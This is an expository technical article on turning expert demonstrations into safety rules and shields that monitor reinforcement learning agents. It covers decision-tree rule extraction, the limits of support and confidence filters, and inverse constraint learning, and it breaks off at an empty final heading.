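# Safety rules learned from demonstrations as runtime monitors for reinforcement learning agents

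## Agents, expert demonstrations and runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a component outside a decision-making program that checks each of the program's actions, or the course of events, while the program runs. Engineers usually write its rules by hand, but the rules can also be extracted from demonstrations, which are recordings of the states an expert met and the actions it took. The expert is a person or a trained program whose behaviour is treated as the model of what is acceptable. In *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning by Identifying Comprehensible Constraints in Expert Demonstrations*, Müller, Böcking and Färber (2022) of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology derived if-then rules from recorded behaviour in simulated control tasks and used them to check, and where necessary change, a learning agent's actions. Their work connects research on learning behaviour from data with research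 on shielding, which derives the permitted actions from a written specification and supplies proofs.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

A hot-water tank example from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the basic terms. The tank holds 100 litres and has one inlet valve, which a controller, the agent, sets to open or closed once a second. The state is everything relevant about the situation at that moment, here the water level, the valve's position and how long the valve has been in that position. The actions are opening and closing the valve. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that is higher when the heater uses less energy. A policy, written π, is the function the agent uses to choose an action in each state. It could be a simple rule, such as "open below 40 litres, otherwise close", or a neural network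 that turns sensor readings into valve commands.

After each action, the environment moves to a new state that depends partly on chance, such as whether someone upstairs runs a bath. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward.

In reinforcement learning, the agent starts without knowing these probabilities and finds a good policy by trying actions, observing the rewards and shifting towards the actions that brought more. It aims for the highest expected return, where the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … and the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The method suits the tank because the heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way that nobody has worked out in advance. The drawback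 is that an agent that learns only from experience has to let the tank overflow before it learns that this can happen.

Designers can attach a penalty to each flood, but Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a penalty does not guarantee safe behavior, even once the agent has stopped exploring and only takes the actions it has found to be best. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) give an example in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, where an agent had to cross a slippery grid beside a lava field, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for entering the lava. Without a shield, the agent reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

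Imitation learning uses no reward and copies recorded behaviour. Suppose a caretaker has worked the tank's valve by hand for years while a logger stored every water level and every turn of the valve. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats each stored state as an input and the caretaker's action as the correct output. The designer collects the pairs (sᵢ, aᵢ), chooses a function π_θ with adjustable parameters θ, and tunes θ to minimise −Σ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ). This sum grows when the function gives a low probability to something the caretaker did. Other methods can learn without recorded actions; *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes that the expert's data may consist only of successive states.

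Behaviour cloning assumes that the expert acts optimally, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states explicitly. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains a further weakness: each action affects the states that follow, so a policy that closely matches the recordings can still fail if it reaches states they do not contain. This difference between the states in the training data and those the agent encounters in use is called distribution shift. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), which uses the narrower term covariate shift, lists it among the main obstacles to trusting cloned policies.

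### What a shield is

Some runtime monitors only raise an alarm. A shield goes further and lets only permitted actions reach the environment. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a map ∇ that assigns to each state s a set ∇(s) of allowed actions, in symbols ∇: S → 2^A. Placed around a policy π, the shield yields a new policy π_∇, which must meet two conditions in every state s:

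- π_∇(s) ∈ ∇(s), so the agent executes only allowed actions;
- if π(s) ∈ ∇(s), then π_∇(s) = π(s), so an allowed action passes through unchanged.

The definition doesn't specify which allowed action the agent takes when its own choice falls outside the set. Some designs replace the forbidden action, while others restrict the agent's options before it chooses. In both cases, an intervention is any occasion when the monitor changes what the agent would have done.

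Neither condition requires the allowed actions to be safe, so any safety a shield provides comes from how its designer chooses the sets ∇(s). A map that allows every action in every state is a shield by this definition, and so is a map that allows exactly one action in each state. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026), which applies shielding to AI agents that operate software tools, proves that a shield permitting only a halt satisfies any safety limit, provided the agent does not start in an unsafe state, and calls that shield "safe and useless". In the water tank example, keeping the valve shut is not even safe, because the tank eventually runs dry.

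### Shields built from a specification

Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea of a shield from earlier work on reactive systems to reinforcement learning. Before the agent starts, they compute the allowed actions from two inputs. The first is a safety specification in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, in which G means "always" and X means "at the next step". For the tank, the specification begins G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100), and two further clauses require the valve to keep any new setting for three seconds, which limits wear. The second input is an abstraction of the environment, a coarse model of what can happen. In the tank's abstraction, between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open. The abstraction omits the heater, which doesn't affect flooding.

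An algorithm then turns both inputs into a game. The agent picks actions, and the environment picks any next water level that the abstraction permits. For the tank, this game has 602 states. The algorithm computes the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. Könighofer and colleagues describe this as a backward sweep that starts from the unsafe states and repeatedly adds every state where the environment can answer each of the agent's actions with a reply that leads into the set collected so far. When there are no more states to add, the remaining states form the winning region. The shield allows an action if it keeps the game inside that region under every possible reply.

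The resulting shield accounts for what may happen after the valve switches, which a simple alarm at 100 litres could not do. It forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because an open valve must stay open for three seconds and may let in 6 litres while nobody draws water. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches at least 4 litres, because a closed valve must stay closed for three seconds and the household may draw 3 litres in that time.

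Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of the shield, correctness and minimum interference. Correctness means that the agent never violates the specification, in training or in use, and that the shield always leaves it at least one action. Minimum interference means that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, that action would carry a real chance of a violation no matter what the agent did afterwards. Neither proof depends on how the agent learns. In a driving simulation with a neural-network learner, the unshielded car was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the shielded car never hit one. The shield took two seconds to compute.

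These guarantees assume that someone has written the right specification and an abstraction that allows for everything the real environment can do. If a pipe bursts and the tank loses 5 litres a second, the proof no longer applies, because the construction counts any event outside the abstraction as a win for the agent. Könighofer and colleagues make the same point about perception. A shield can keep a drone out of every state labelled "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system has recognised the obstacle. Alshiekh and colleagues accept that the main downside of their method is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when, but they consider this unavoidable wherever the allowed actions depend on the state.

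Much of the work published in 2026 tries to loosen these requirements. Worst-case reasoning blocks any action with even a tiny chance of disaster, which in an uncertain environment may be most of them. The natural remedy is to tolerate a small probability of harm, but Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can hold every policy to a probabilistic limit and also leave every acceptable policy alone. Suppose an agent is equally likely to reach either of two places, each offering a safe action and a disastrous one, and the specification tolerates disaster half the time. A policy that takes the disastrous action in only one of the places meets the specification, while a policy that takes it in both does not. The shield has information only about the place the agent has reached. If it allows the disastrous action in both places,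 it permits the second policy, and if it blocks the action in either, it interferes with an acceptable policy.

Other researchers have tried to remove the need for a known model. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) describe the assumption of a known model as "seldom met in practice". They use sampled transitions to estimate a range of probabilities that contains the true ones with high confidence, then build a shield that is safe against the worst case in that range. Brorholt and colleagues make such estimates while the agent is still learning, assuming that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. In one of their tests, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well. The policy trained without a shield earned a reward of 30.35, and 99.2 per cent of its episodes ended in a safety violation.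 With a shield built from estimates, the reward was 8.27 and the violation rate 3.9 per cent. With a shield built from the true probabilities, they were 19.86 and 4.5 per cent. The shield built from estimates was therefore about as safe as the one built from the true probabilities, but the agent earned less than half as much reward with it.

The guarantee weakens as knowledge of the environment shrinks. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes one method with three modes. The method guarantees safety from the first step of training if it has the exact transition probabilities, gives a statistical guarantee if it has an estimated model, and has only a proof that the learned estimate of risk converges if it has no model. The method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) also does not need a complete model. The agent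 learns how likely a whole manoeuvre, such as driving to the next crossing, is to end safely. On a large simulated city map, this cut violations during training by 87 per cent compared with the same kind of learner without a shield.

Pranger and Könighofer report that shielding has seen little use in reinforcement learning research. Their software now handles the integration, and they name building a model as the remaining barrier. The software still works only for small state spaces. In all of this work, a person still specifies what counts as unsafe. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues start from a given logical formula, and Ascari and colleagues start from a logic program whose rules they assume are correct.

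### Learning the rules instead

For many tasks nobody can supply that statement. Few people could define considerate driving at a busy roundabout in temporal logic, but many people drive that way every day, and recordings of them are easy to obtain. Müller and colleagues assume that some person or program can already perform the task. They record what it does and use a decision tree to learn rules from the recordings. Each rule pairs a condition on the state with an action. The method needs neither a specification nor a model of the environment, can use existing data, and produces rules that people can read.

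A rule learned from demonstrations comes without a proof of safety. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses decision trees, but to explain a shield that an algorithm has already computed from a model. Its tree sorts every state exactly as the shield does, so the model's guarantee still applies. A learned rule is supported only by a count, for example that the expert took a certain action in 95 out of 100 similar cases. The count contains no information about what would have followed from a different action. If the caretaker always shut the valve at 70 litres out of habit, the resulting rule would appear just as well supported as one that prevented a flood. And if the caretaker never let the tank run low, the recordings would offer no guidance for a nearly empty tank. Müller and colleagues acknowledge this second problem, writing that a guarantee against wrong decisions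 is possible only if the demonstrations cover all critical states, and that only the expert can verify whether they do.

A safety rule learned from demonstrations can still come with a proof. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, learn a function of the state that marks out a safe region, and give conditions under which a controller can provably stay inside it. Those conditions require sufficiently dense data and a model of the system's dynamics with known error bounds, whereas Müller and colleagues set out to do without a dynamics model.

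Without such a model, the case for a learned monitor rests on the assumption that an agent held to a safe expert's choices should also behave safely. One of the Karlsruhe experiments gives reason to doubt that holding an agent closer to the expert makes it safer. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the expert was itself a trained agent, and it steered for the landing pad even from far away. Rules derived from its behaviour raised the average reward of an untrained agent that otherwise acted at random. But they also forced that agent into the expert's risky approaches, which it lacked the skill to complete, and it crashed where simply landing away from the pad would have been safe.

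## Turning demonstrations into rules with a decision tree

Müller and colleagues record 15,000 time steps of states and actions from a trained expert agent in each environment and extract the rules from this data. The extraction method measures only how regularly the expert did something, so the LunarLander expert's risky approaches ended up in the rules.

### Growing a tree and cutting its paths

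A decision tree sorts states by a series of yes-or-no questions. Each question usually compares one feature of the state with a threshold, such as whether the nearest obstacle is less than two metres away. Müller and colleagues grow their tree with CART (classification and regression trees), a standard algorithm that learns from labelled examples. Each example here is a recorded state, labelled with the action the expert took in it. CART looks for the question that splits the examples into two groups with as little mixture of actions as possible, then does the same within each group. The usual measure of mixture is the Gini index, which Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, write as

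1 − Σ pₖ²,

where pₖ is the share of the group's states in which the expert took action k. The index is 0 when the expert always took the same action and 0.5 when two actions are equally common.

If nothing stops it, CART keeps splitting until each final group, called a leaf, contains a single action or the data offer no further way to divide it. Every path from the root of the tree to a leaf could then serve as a rule, but there would usually be far too many to read. Müller and colleagues therefore filter the paths with two measures from association rule mining, a field that looks for patterns such as which goods shoppers buy together. Suppose that n of the N recorded states reach a certain node of the tree, and that the expert took the most frequent action in m of those n. Then

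support = n / N and confidence = m / n.

The algorithm follows each path from the root and checks these two values at every node. At the first node where both exceed their set minimums, it cuts off everything below and keeps the shortened path. A path with no such node yields no rule. Paths cut at the same node become identical, so the algorithm removes the duplicates. To turn each remaining path into a rule, it joins the answers along the path with "and" and attaches the most frequent action at the path's last node.

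The algorithm always cuts at the first node that qualifies, so at most one rule applies in any state, and the rules cannot contradict each other.

In their main experiments, Müller and colleagues set the minimum support to 0.005 and the minimum confidence to 0.95. With 15,000 recorded time steps, a condition must hold in more than 75 of them before it can become a rule. The two minimums also determine the number of rules.

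### Why neither depth nor the Gini index decides where to stop

A more familiar way to keep a tree small is to limit its depth. Müller and colleagues reject this because a depth limit stops the splitting regardless of what the last node contains. If the expert braked in half of that node's states and accelerated in the other half, the node doesn't yield a clear rule.

They also considered stopping once the Gini index is low enough. They objected that, where many actions are available, a node in which the expert used only a few of them can have a low index without clearly favouring one action. This is true only of a loose limit. The sum Σ pₖ² cannot exceed the largest share, so a node with a Gini index of 0.05 or less must have one action in at least 95 per cent of its states. A strict limit would therefore have ensured that one action dominated, but confidence expresses this requirement directly,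 in a number that a reader of the rule can interpret. The Gini index also ignores the size of the group, so three identical cases get a perfect score of 0. Support excludes such small groups.

### Continuous actions

The algorithm counts actions, so it needs a finite list of them. A brake pedal can take any value from 0 to 1, so Müller and colleagues divide the range into intervals, and they call the number of intervals the divider. They run the algorithm separately for each action, for example once for the brake and once for the accelerator. In their test with a simulated two-legged walker, they set the divider to two, so a rule can only require the upper or lower half of a range.

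They suggest that using more intervals might work better in complex environments. This would also make the minimum confidence harder to reach. Suppose an expert brakes in 78 of 80 similar states, with a force spread evenly between half and full. With two intervals, all 78 braking actions fall into the upper one, for a confidence of 0.975. With ten intervals, they are spread over five, each holding not much more than a fifth of the total, and the rule disappears although the expert's behaviour hasn't changed. Because the algorithm runs separately for each action, no single rule can require a combination, such as braking gently while steering hard.

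### A worked example

Suppose an operator drives a delivery cart around a warehouse, and the log contains 1,000 states. The cart has five actions: go straight, keep left, brake, steer around something and swerve. For each state, the log records whether the cart is in a marked corridor, whether an obstacle is near and whether a pedestrian is stepping out. For simplicity, no two of these conditions occur together.

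The Gini index of the whole log is 0.528. Splitting on the corridor lowers it to 0.377, averaged over the two resulting groups and weighted by their size. Splitting on the obstacle lowers it to 0.418, and splitting on the pedestrian only to 0.524. CART therefore splits on the corridor first, then the obstacle and finally the pedestrian. Frequency already affects this order, since the pedestrian split separates its three cases perfectly but comes last because there are only three. The algorithm then applies a minimum support of 0.005 and a minimum confidence of 0.95 to the tree's four leaves.

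| Situation | States | What the operator did | Support | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked corridor | 400 | 392 keep left, 8 straight | 0.400 | 0.980 | Rule: keep left |
| Obstacle near | 80 | 78 brake, 2 steer | 0.080 | 0.975 | Rule: brake |
| Pedestrian stepping out | 3 | 3 swerve | 0.003 | 1.000 | Dropped, support too low |
| Open floor | 517 | 300 straight, 217 left | 0.517 | 0.580 | Dropped, confidence too low |

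None of the higher nodes qualifies. At the root, for example, the most frequent action is keeping left, which accounts for 609 of 1,000 states, so its confidence is only 0.609. This leaves two rules, one for braking near an obstacle and one for keeping left in the corridor.

The operator may keep left in the corridor because forklifts use the other side, or out of habit. The log doesn't record why, and the corridor rule is better supported than the braking rule by both measures. The operator braked every time a pedestrian stepped out, and this is the behavior that may have prevented an injury, but the filter removes the braking rule because it happened only three times.

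If the rule is missing, the cart's own policy can still swerve. The outcome is worse if the three pedestrians stepped out in the marked corridor. The corridor node then contains 403 states, and the operator kept left in 392 of them, so the node's confidence is 0.973. The algorithm cuts the path there, before it reaches the question about pedestrians. The resulting rule requires the cart to keep left even when a pedestrian is in front of it, so a monitor enforcing this rule would override a correct swerve. A lower minimum support would recover the pedestrian rule in the original example but would not help here, because the algorithm cuts the path higher up the tree.

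### Regularity is a poor guide to danger

Support and confidence measure how regular a piece of behaviour is. How much harm would follow from behaving differently is a separate quantity, and an identity that Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, uses to study policies rewritten as rules shows where it enters. Suppose a student policy S imitates an expert E, and both always choose the same action in the same state. The return the student loses is

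J(E) − J(S) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ d(s) · A(s),

where the sum runs over the states in which the two disagree. J is the expected return, and d(s) is the share of time the expert spends in state s, with later visits counting for less. A(s) is the student's gain if it took the expert's action once in state s and then continued as before.

Support is a rough estimate of d, and confidence describes how consistently the expert acted, but neither contains information about A. Suppose that failing to swerve for a pedestrian reduces the cart's return by 1,000 units, while leaving the left side of the corridor reduces it by 1. Ignoring the common factor 1/(1 − γ), a student that never swerves loses 0.003 × 1,000 = 3 units, and a student that never keeps left loses at most 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 units. The filter therefore discards a rule that prevents more than seven times as much loss as the rule it keeps.

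Garrido-Merchán can calculate such losses exactly in a key-and-door puzzle with 16,944 reachable states because the puzzle's workings are fully known. A log of someone driving a cart is enough to estimate d but not A.

Researchers in data mining have long known a version of this problem. In 1999 Liu, Hsu and Ma, in *Mining Association Rules with Multiple Minimum Supports*, discussed what they call the rare item problem, using the example of a supermarket. Customers seldom buy food processors, but each sale brings in more profit than a loaf of bread. A high minimum support hides every rule about food processors, while a low one lets in a mass of meaningless rules about bread, cheese and milk. Their solution is to give each item its own minimum and to judge a rule by the lowest minimum among its items. (They also count support slightly differently, as the share of cases in which the condition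 and the consequence both hold, which would give the braking rule 0.078 instead of 0.08.)

With a separate minimum of 0.001 for pedestrians, the cart's swerving rule would be kept, but someone has to decide that pedestrians need one. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues set the minimums in proportion to how often each item occurs, which protects rare items whether or not they matter.

Müller and colleagues propose a different remedy for the expert's unwanted habits: recording demonstrations only of safety-relevant situations. If the cart's log contained only the 83 obstacle and pedestrian states, the pedestrian rule would have a support of 3/83, or 0.036, and would pass easily, and the corridor habit would be gone. This remedy also requires someone who already knows which situations are dangerous.

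Ringer and Tokic came across the problem while simplifying trees extracted from trained neural networks. One of their methods removes the least-visited nodes first, on the assumption that they are less important, which is similar to applying a minimum support. They found that some rarely visited nodes were crucial for the reward. Their algorithm therefore runs the shortened tree in the environment after each batch of cuts and accepts the batch only if the reward has not fallen too far. If it has, the algorithm splits the batch in half and tries again until it has isolated the nodes that the policy needs. The filter in the Karlsruhe method does not test how its cuts affect the reward.

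Testing for average reward can miss rare failures. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) examined six tree-based policies for CartPole, a standard task in which a cart must balance a pole without leaving its track. All six earned close to the maximum reward, but none could be proved safe for 200 steps. One of the trees, which imitated a trained agent, failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting positions. A test of 1,000 episodes would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a start.

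### Rules that prescribe and rules that forbid

A rule can prescribe an action, as in "if an obstacle is near, brake", or forbid one, as in "if an obstacle is near, do not go straight". When an obstacle is near, the delivery cart can choose from four of its five actions under the second rule but only one under the first.

Müller and colleagues describe their rules as safety rules that the agent must not violate. Each rule prescribes a single action, because the last step of their algorithm attaches one action to each condition and their monitor treats every other action as a violation. In the cart example, the operator twice steered around an obstacle instead of braking. The method assumes that the demonstrated behaviour is safe, so steering was safe on those two occasions, but the braking rule treats it as a violation.

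To forbid one action and leave the rest open, a designer needs evidence about that action. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* obtains it from a model of the environment. For each action in each state, the method calculates the probability of an accident within a set number of steps, assuming the agent makes the safest available choices afterwards. The shield then allows every action whose risk is within a chosen threshold. In one example, a vehicle less than five metres from an obstacle may only brake, while at a greater distance it may also keep its speed. Near the obstacle, this has the same effect as a rule that prescribes braking, but the restriction comes from the calculated risk of the alternatives. A tree for whole sets of allowed actions tends to become very large, so the method splits its explanations among several smaller trees.

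The agent's own estimates of each action's return are another source of evidence. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) extracts positive and negative rules from trained agents. A positive rule describes states in which the agent takes a certain action, and a negative rule describes states in which it gives that action the lowest estimated return. Recorded actions are enough to learn the positive rules, but the negative rules require the estimates, which a log of human driving does not contain.

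Even then, an action the agent avoids is not necessarily dangerous. In a Pac-Man game, one of the negative rules is "do not go north if there is a wall to the north". Running into the wall only wastes a move and loses 1 point, whereas colliding with a ghost loses 500. Tappler and colleagues also filter their rules by frequency and consistency, requiring each to apply in at least 1 per cent of cases and to be right in at least 90 per cent. They then extend each rule to similar situations, such as walls in the other three directions. In a test that the Karlsruhe method lacks, they enforce the extended rules while the agent plays and keep them only if the score improves. In the original-sized level with capsules, the average score rose from 1,590.5 to 2,013.6, while training the agent for twice as long brought no improvement.

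Prohibitions can also be learned from demonstrations alone, given further assumptions. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) takes this approach.

### What newer extraction methods change

Some newer methods make the rules depend less on how often each state was visited. An agent visits some regions, such as the area around its starting point, far more often than others, so *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) groups the visited states into clusters and samples every cluster equally often. It then adds a little random noise to each sampled state and records the action the original policy would take there. If the delivery cart's three pedestrian states formed their own cluster, they would count as much as a cluster of several hundred corridor states. VIPER, a 2018 method described in *SPOT* (2025), uses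 the expert's estimates of return to concentrate on the states that matter most, which adds some of the missing information about A. Both approaches suit an expert that is a program, because a warehouse operator cannot answer thousands of hypothetical questions and a log of past shifts contains only the actions that were taken.

The rules have also become more expressive. The questions in Lopez-Miguel and colleagues' trees can combine several features, such as position and speed, and their rules give a continuous action as a formula instead of an interval. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, two rules perform as well as the original neural network. One sets the acceleration to 0.8x + 0.4 and the other to 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9, where x is the scaled position and v the scaled velocity. With a divider of two, the Karlsruhe method could only have narrowed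 the acceleration to one half of its range.

Garrido-Merchán writes rules about objects and their relations in the logic programming language Prolog. Nine such rules, learned on an 8 × 8 grid where the agent must find a key and open a door, also worked on 6 × 6 and 16 × 16 grids, with typical returns of 0.947 and 0.988. Decision trees that referred to cells by their coordinates earned no reward on either of those grids. But on CartPole, which has only a few continuous measurements and no objects or relations to describe, the Prolog rules earned less reward than an ordinary decision tree in all 15 runs.

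Other researchers use a coding agent, an AI system that writes and tests software, to turn demonstrations into a program instead of a tree. *Encore* and *Pixel Code Policy* both do this for robots. *Encore* (2026) works from a few demonstrations and presents the program as an alternative to neural networks, whose behaviour nobody can read, audit or edit. In *Pixel Code Policy* (2026), the agent works from dozens of demonstrations (50 for folding a garment). It uses some of them to adjust the program's numerical settings, then checks whether the program also reproduces the rest. This check can expose a pattern that arose by chance, but it cannot reveal a danger that appears in none of the recordings, and a habit that the demonstrators follow consistently will easily pass it.

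König and colleagues look for dangers that the recordings don't contain. Their method follows all possible starting positions through the tree and the environment step by step until it proves the policy safe for a fixed period or finds states that may lead to a failure. It then retrains the tree with about half of the episodes starting from those states, even if those states are rare. In a continuous version of Mountain Car, where safety meant reaching the goal within 200 steps, none of the 12 original trees was safe from every starting position. After at most five rounds of retraining, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof of safety, compared with 46 of 60 when the retraining used ordinary starting positions. In CartPole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but no tree was proved safe for the full 200 because the computation ran out of memory. The method also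 requires an exact description of how the environment behaves.

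## Unsafe actions and actions the expert merely did not take

The delivery cart's braking rule treats steering around an obstacle as a violation, although the operator did this safely twice. A rule that forbids only dangerous actions would avoid the problem, but recordings contain only what the expert did. An action can be absent because it is dangerous, because it is useless or because the expert never needed it. If the operator never drove the cart down the stairs, in circles or into a storage bay that happened to be empty, the log does not show which of these omissions was for safety.

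Inverse constraint learning, also called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, tries to distinguish unsafe actions from actions the expert merely did not take. A constraint here consists of a cost for each state-action pair and a limit on the total cost.

### Why the recordings cannot settle the question

Suppose the cart can carry goods from the dock to the packing station by three routes: a direct aisle (4 minutes), a side corridor (6 minutes) and an outer loop (9 minutes). The operator always takes the side corridor. The recorded actions alone are compatible with any constraint that allows this corridor, whether it forbids the aisle, the loop, both or neither.

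Knowing the operator's goal narrows this down. If the operator wants to save time and knows the building, the aisle must be off limits, because it would otherwise have been the better choice. But someone in a hurry would avoid the loop whether or not it was allowed. A constraint that forbids only the aisle therefore fits the log as well as one that also forbids the loop, however long the log gets, because the two differ only in states the operator never visited. The difference matters once a fallen pallet blocks the side corridor. A monitor with the narrower constraint lets the cart take the loop, while one with the wider constraint leaves it no route.

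*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a recorded detour that three different forbidden regions explain equally well. A common remedy is to choose the smallest constraint that accounts for the behaviour, which in the warehouse would forbid only the aisle. This is a convention for breaking ties, and the log contains no evidence that the loop is safe.

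Many methods also assume that the expert is slightly erratic, which favours the wider constraint. In the maximum entropy model, which most of the methods in the survey use, the probability of a permitted route is proportional to e to the power of its reward. With a reward of −1 per minute, an unconstrained operator would take the side corridor on 12 per cent of trips. Forbidding the aisle raises the figure to 95 per cent, and forbidding the loop as well raises it to 100 per cent. The fit improves with every unused route that the constraint forbids. After 100 trips through the side corridor, the log is about 130 times as probable under the wider constraint as under the narrower one, even though an operator who never wastes time would have produced the same log under either. To counter this, the methods penalise larger constraints.

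The operator may also take the detour because they dislike the aisle. Most methods rule this out by assuming that the expert's reward is known. Liu and colleagues' survey shows why it matters whether a method learns a constraint or a dislike. Suppose the shortest path has a reward of 10, the second shortest has a reward of 9, and the expert always takes the second. A penalty of 1.5 on the shortest path explains this as well as a prohibition does. If the second path's reward later falls to 8, an agent that learned the penalty switches to the shortest path, which is worth 8.5 after the penalty, but an agent that learned the prohibition does not.

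### Looking for rewards the expert passed up

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) turn the reasoning about the aisle into an algorithm in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. Their example is a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making toast or clearing the table. They assume that the task's reward r is known and look for behaviour that would have earned more reward than the expert's. Since the expert did not choose such behaviour, it was probably forbidden.

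Let J(π, f) be the expected sum of a quantity f over an episode in which the agent follows policy π. Let π_E be the expert's policy and F_c the set of candidate constraints. Kim and colleagues then solve

minimise over π: J(π_E, r) − J(π, r)

subject to: J(π, c) − J(π_E, c) ≤ 0 for every c in F_c.

The solution is the policy that earns the most reward while being at least as safe as the expert under every candidate constraint. Ordinary imitation would require the policy to match the expert, but here it is allowed to be safer.

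The algorithm treats this as a game between a policy and a constraint. It starts with a candidate constraint and trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible without exceeding the expert's cost under that constraint. Then it picks the candidate that best separates the policies trained so far from the expert, giving them high costs and the expert a low one, and trains again. In the warehouse, the first policy takes the aisle, so the next constraint puts a cost on the aisle. The next policy takes the side corridor, and no candidate constraint separates it from the operator.

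Kim and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 concerns the constraints that the algorithm produces over many rounds. Under at least one of them, the trained policy π satisfies

J(π, c\*) − J(π_E, c\*) ≤ ε̄T and J(π, r) ≥ J(π_E, r),

where c\* is the true constraint and T is the length of an episode. The number ε̄ is the constraint player's average regret, meaning how far its choices fell short of the best single choice in hindsight, and it approaches zero as the rounds continue. The policy therefore earns at least as much as the expert and is almost as safe. The proof assumes that F_c contains the true constraint and ignores the errors that come from having a limited number of recordings.

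The theorem covers the trained policy but doesn't establish that the learned constraint is close to the true one. The constraint can be wrong in states that policy never visits. In Kim and colleagues' experiments with a simulated four-legged robot, the algorithm found the true limit when they restricted the candidate constraints to linear functions of the relevant quantity, such as the robot's speed. When they added random noise to the expert's actions, the algorithm no longer found the exact limit, but the trained policy still earned more reward than the expert and was just as safe. An incorrect constraint is a more serious problem for a monitor, which may have to guard a different policy.

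*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) gives a precise condition under which missed reward proves that a sequence of actions the expert did not take is unsafe. The alternative sequence starts from a state in the recordings. If its reward, plus the most the agent could still safely earn afterwards, exceeds what the expert earned from that state on, at least one step of the alternative must break the constraint. Otherwise the expert could have done better by following it, which contradicts the assumption that the expert was optimal.

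One method fits a model of the environment to recordings of the expert, varies the expert's actions slightly, simulates the results and treats the variants that earn higher reward as examples of unsafe behaviour. This avoids putting a robot in danger to collect the examples. In four simulated mazes, the average overlap between the learned and the true forbidden region was 0.707, where 1 is a perfect match. An earlier method, ICSDICE, reached 0.425 even though it also had recordings of behaviour that might have been unsafe. On five simulated robots, the new method had 35 to 97 per cent fewer violations than ICSDICE.

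The proof assumes an optimal expert and a complete reward, but Zhang and colleagues do not expect these conditions to hold exactly in practice. If the reward counts only travel time, and keeping left in the corridor slows the cart down, the operator's habit will look like evidence that the right-hand side is dangerous. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) relaxes the assumption that the reward is known. Its method, MOCI, groups recordings that reflect similar preferences and learns each group's preferences along with the constraint that all groups share.

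### What several tasks add

The cart's policy stopped at the side corridor because it always took the fastest permitted route. Many training methods keep a policy somewhat random so that it continues to explore, and such a policy would sometimes take the loop. The constraint player could then distinguish the policy from the operator by forbidding the loop as well. If a policy occasionally visits every reachable state, the constraint player has an incentive to forbid every state the expert did not visit. Kim and colleagues therefore warn that learning from a single task tends to produce a constraint that forbids everything the expert did not do, including safe actions.

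They use recordings of several tasks that have different rewards but share the same constraint. Suppose the operator sometimes collects parcels from a shelf on the outer loop. On those trips the operator would violate a constraint that forbids the loop, so that constraint separates the operator from the learner less well. The algorithm adds up the differences between the operator and the learner over all tasks before choosing a constraint.

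Kim and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze with ten tasks, each with its own combination of start and goal. The robot could pass through the walls but incurred a cost for doing so. When the algorithm used a single task, it learned imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a separate constraint from each task and then combining the ten also failed. When the algorithm used all ten tasks together, it approximately recovered the maze.

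Recovering a constraint exactly requires far more. With |S| states and |A| actions, the constraint has |S||A| unknown costs, and Kim and colleagues' Lemma 3.2 requires that many distinct experts. Each expert must be optimal for its own task, the constraint must prevent each from earning more reward, and none may behave like a mixture of the others. A problem the size of the water tank game, with 602 states and two actions, would require 1,204 experts.

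Kim and colleagues consider this too demanding, and unnecessary if the agent will only have reason to visit some of the states. They prove a weaker result for tasks drawn at random from a fixed distribution. With enough training tasks, a policy trained under the learned constraint is, on average, nearly as safe as the expert on new tasks from the same distribution, but it could still fail seriously on an unusual task.

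### Mixtures of demonstrated behaviour

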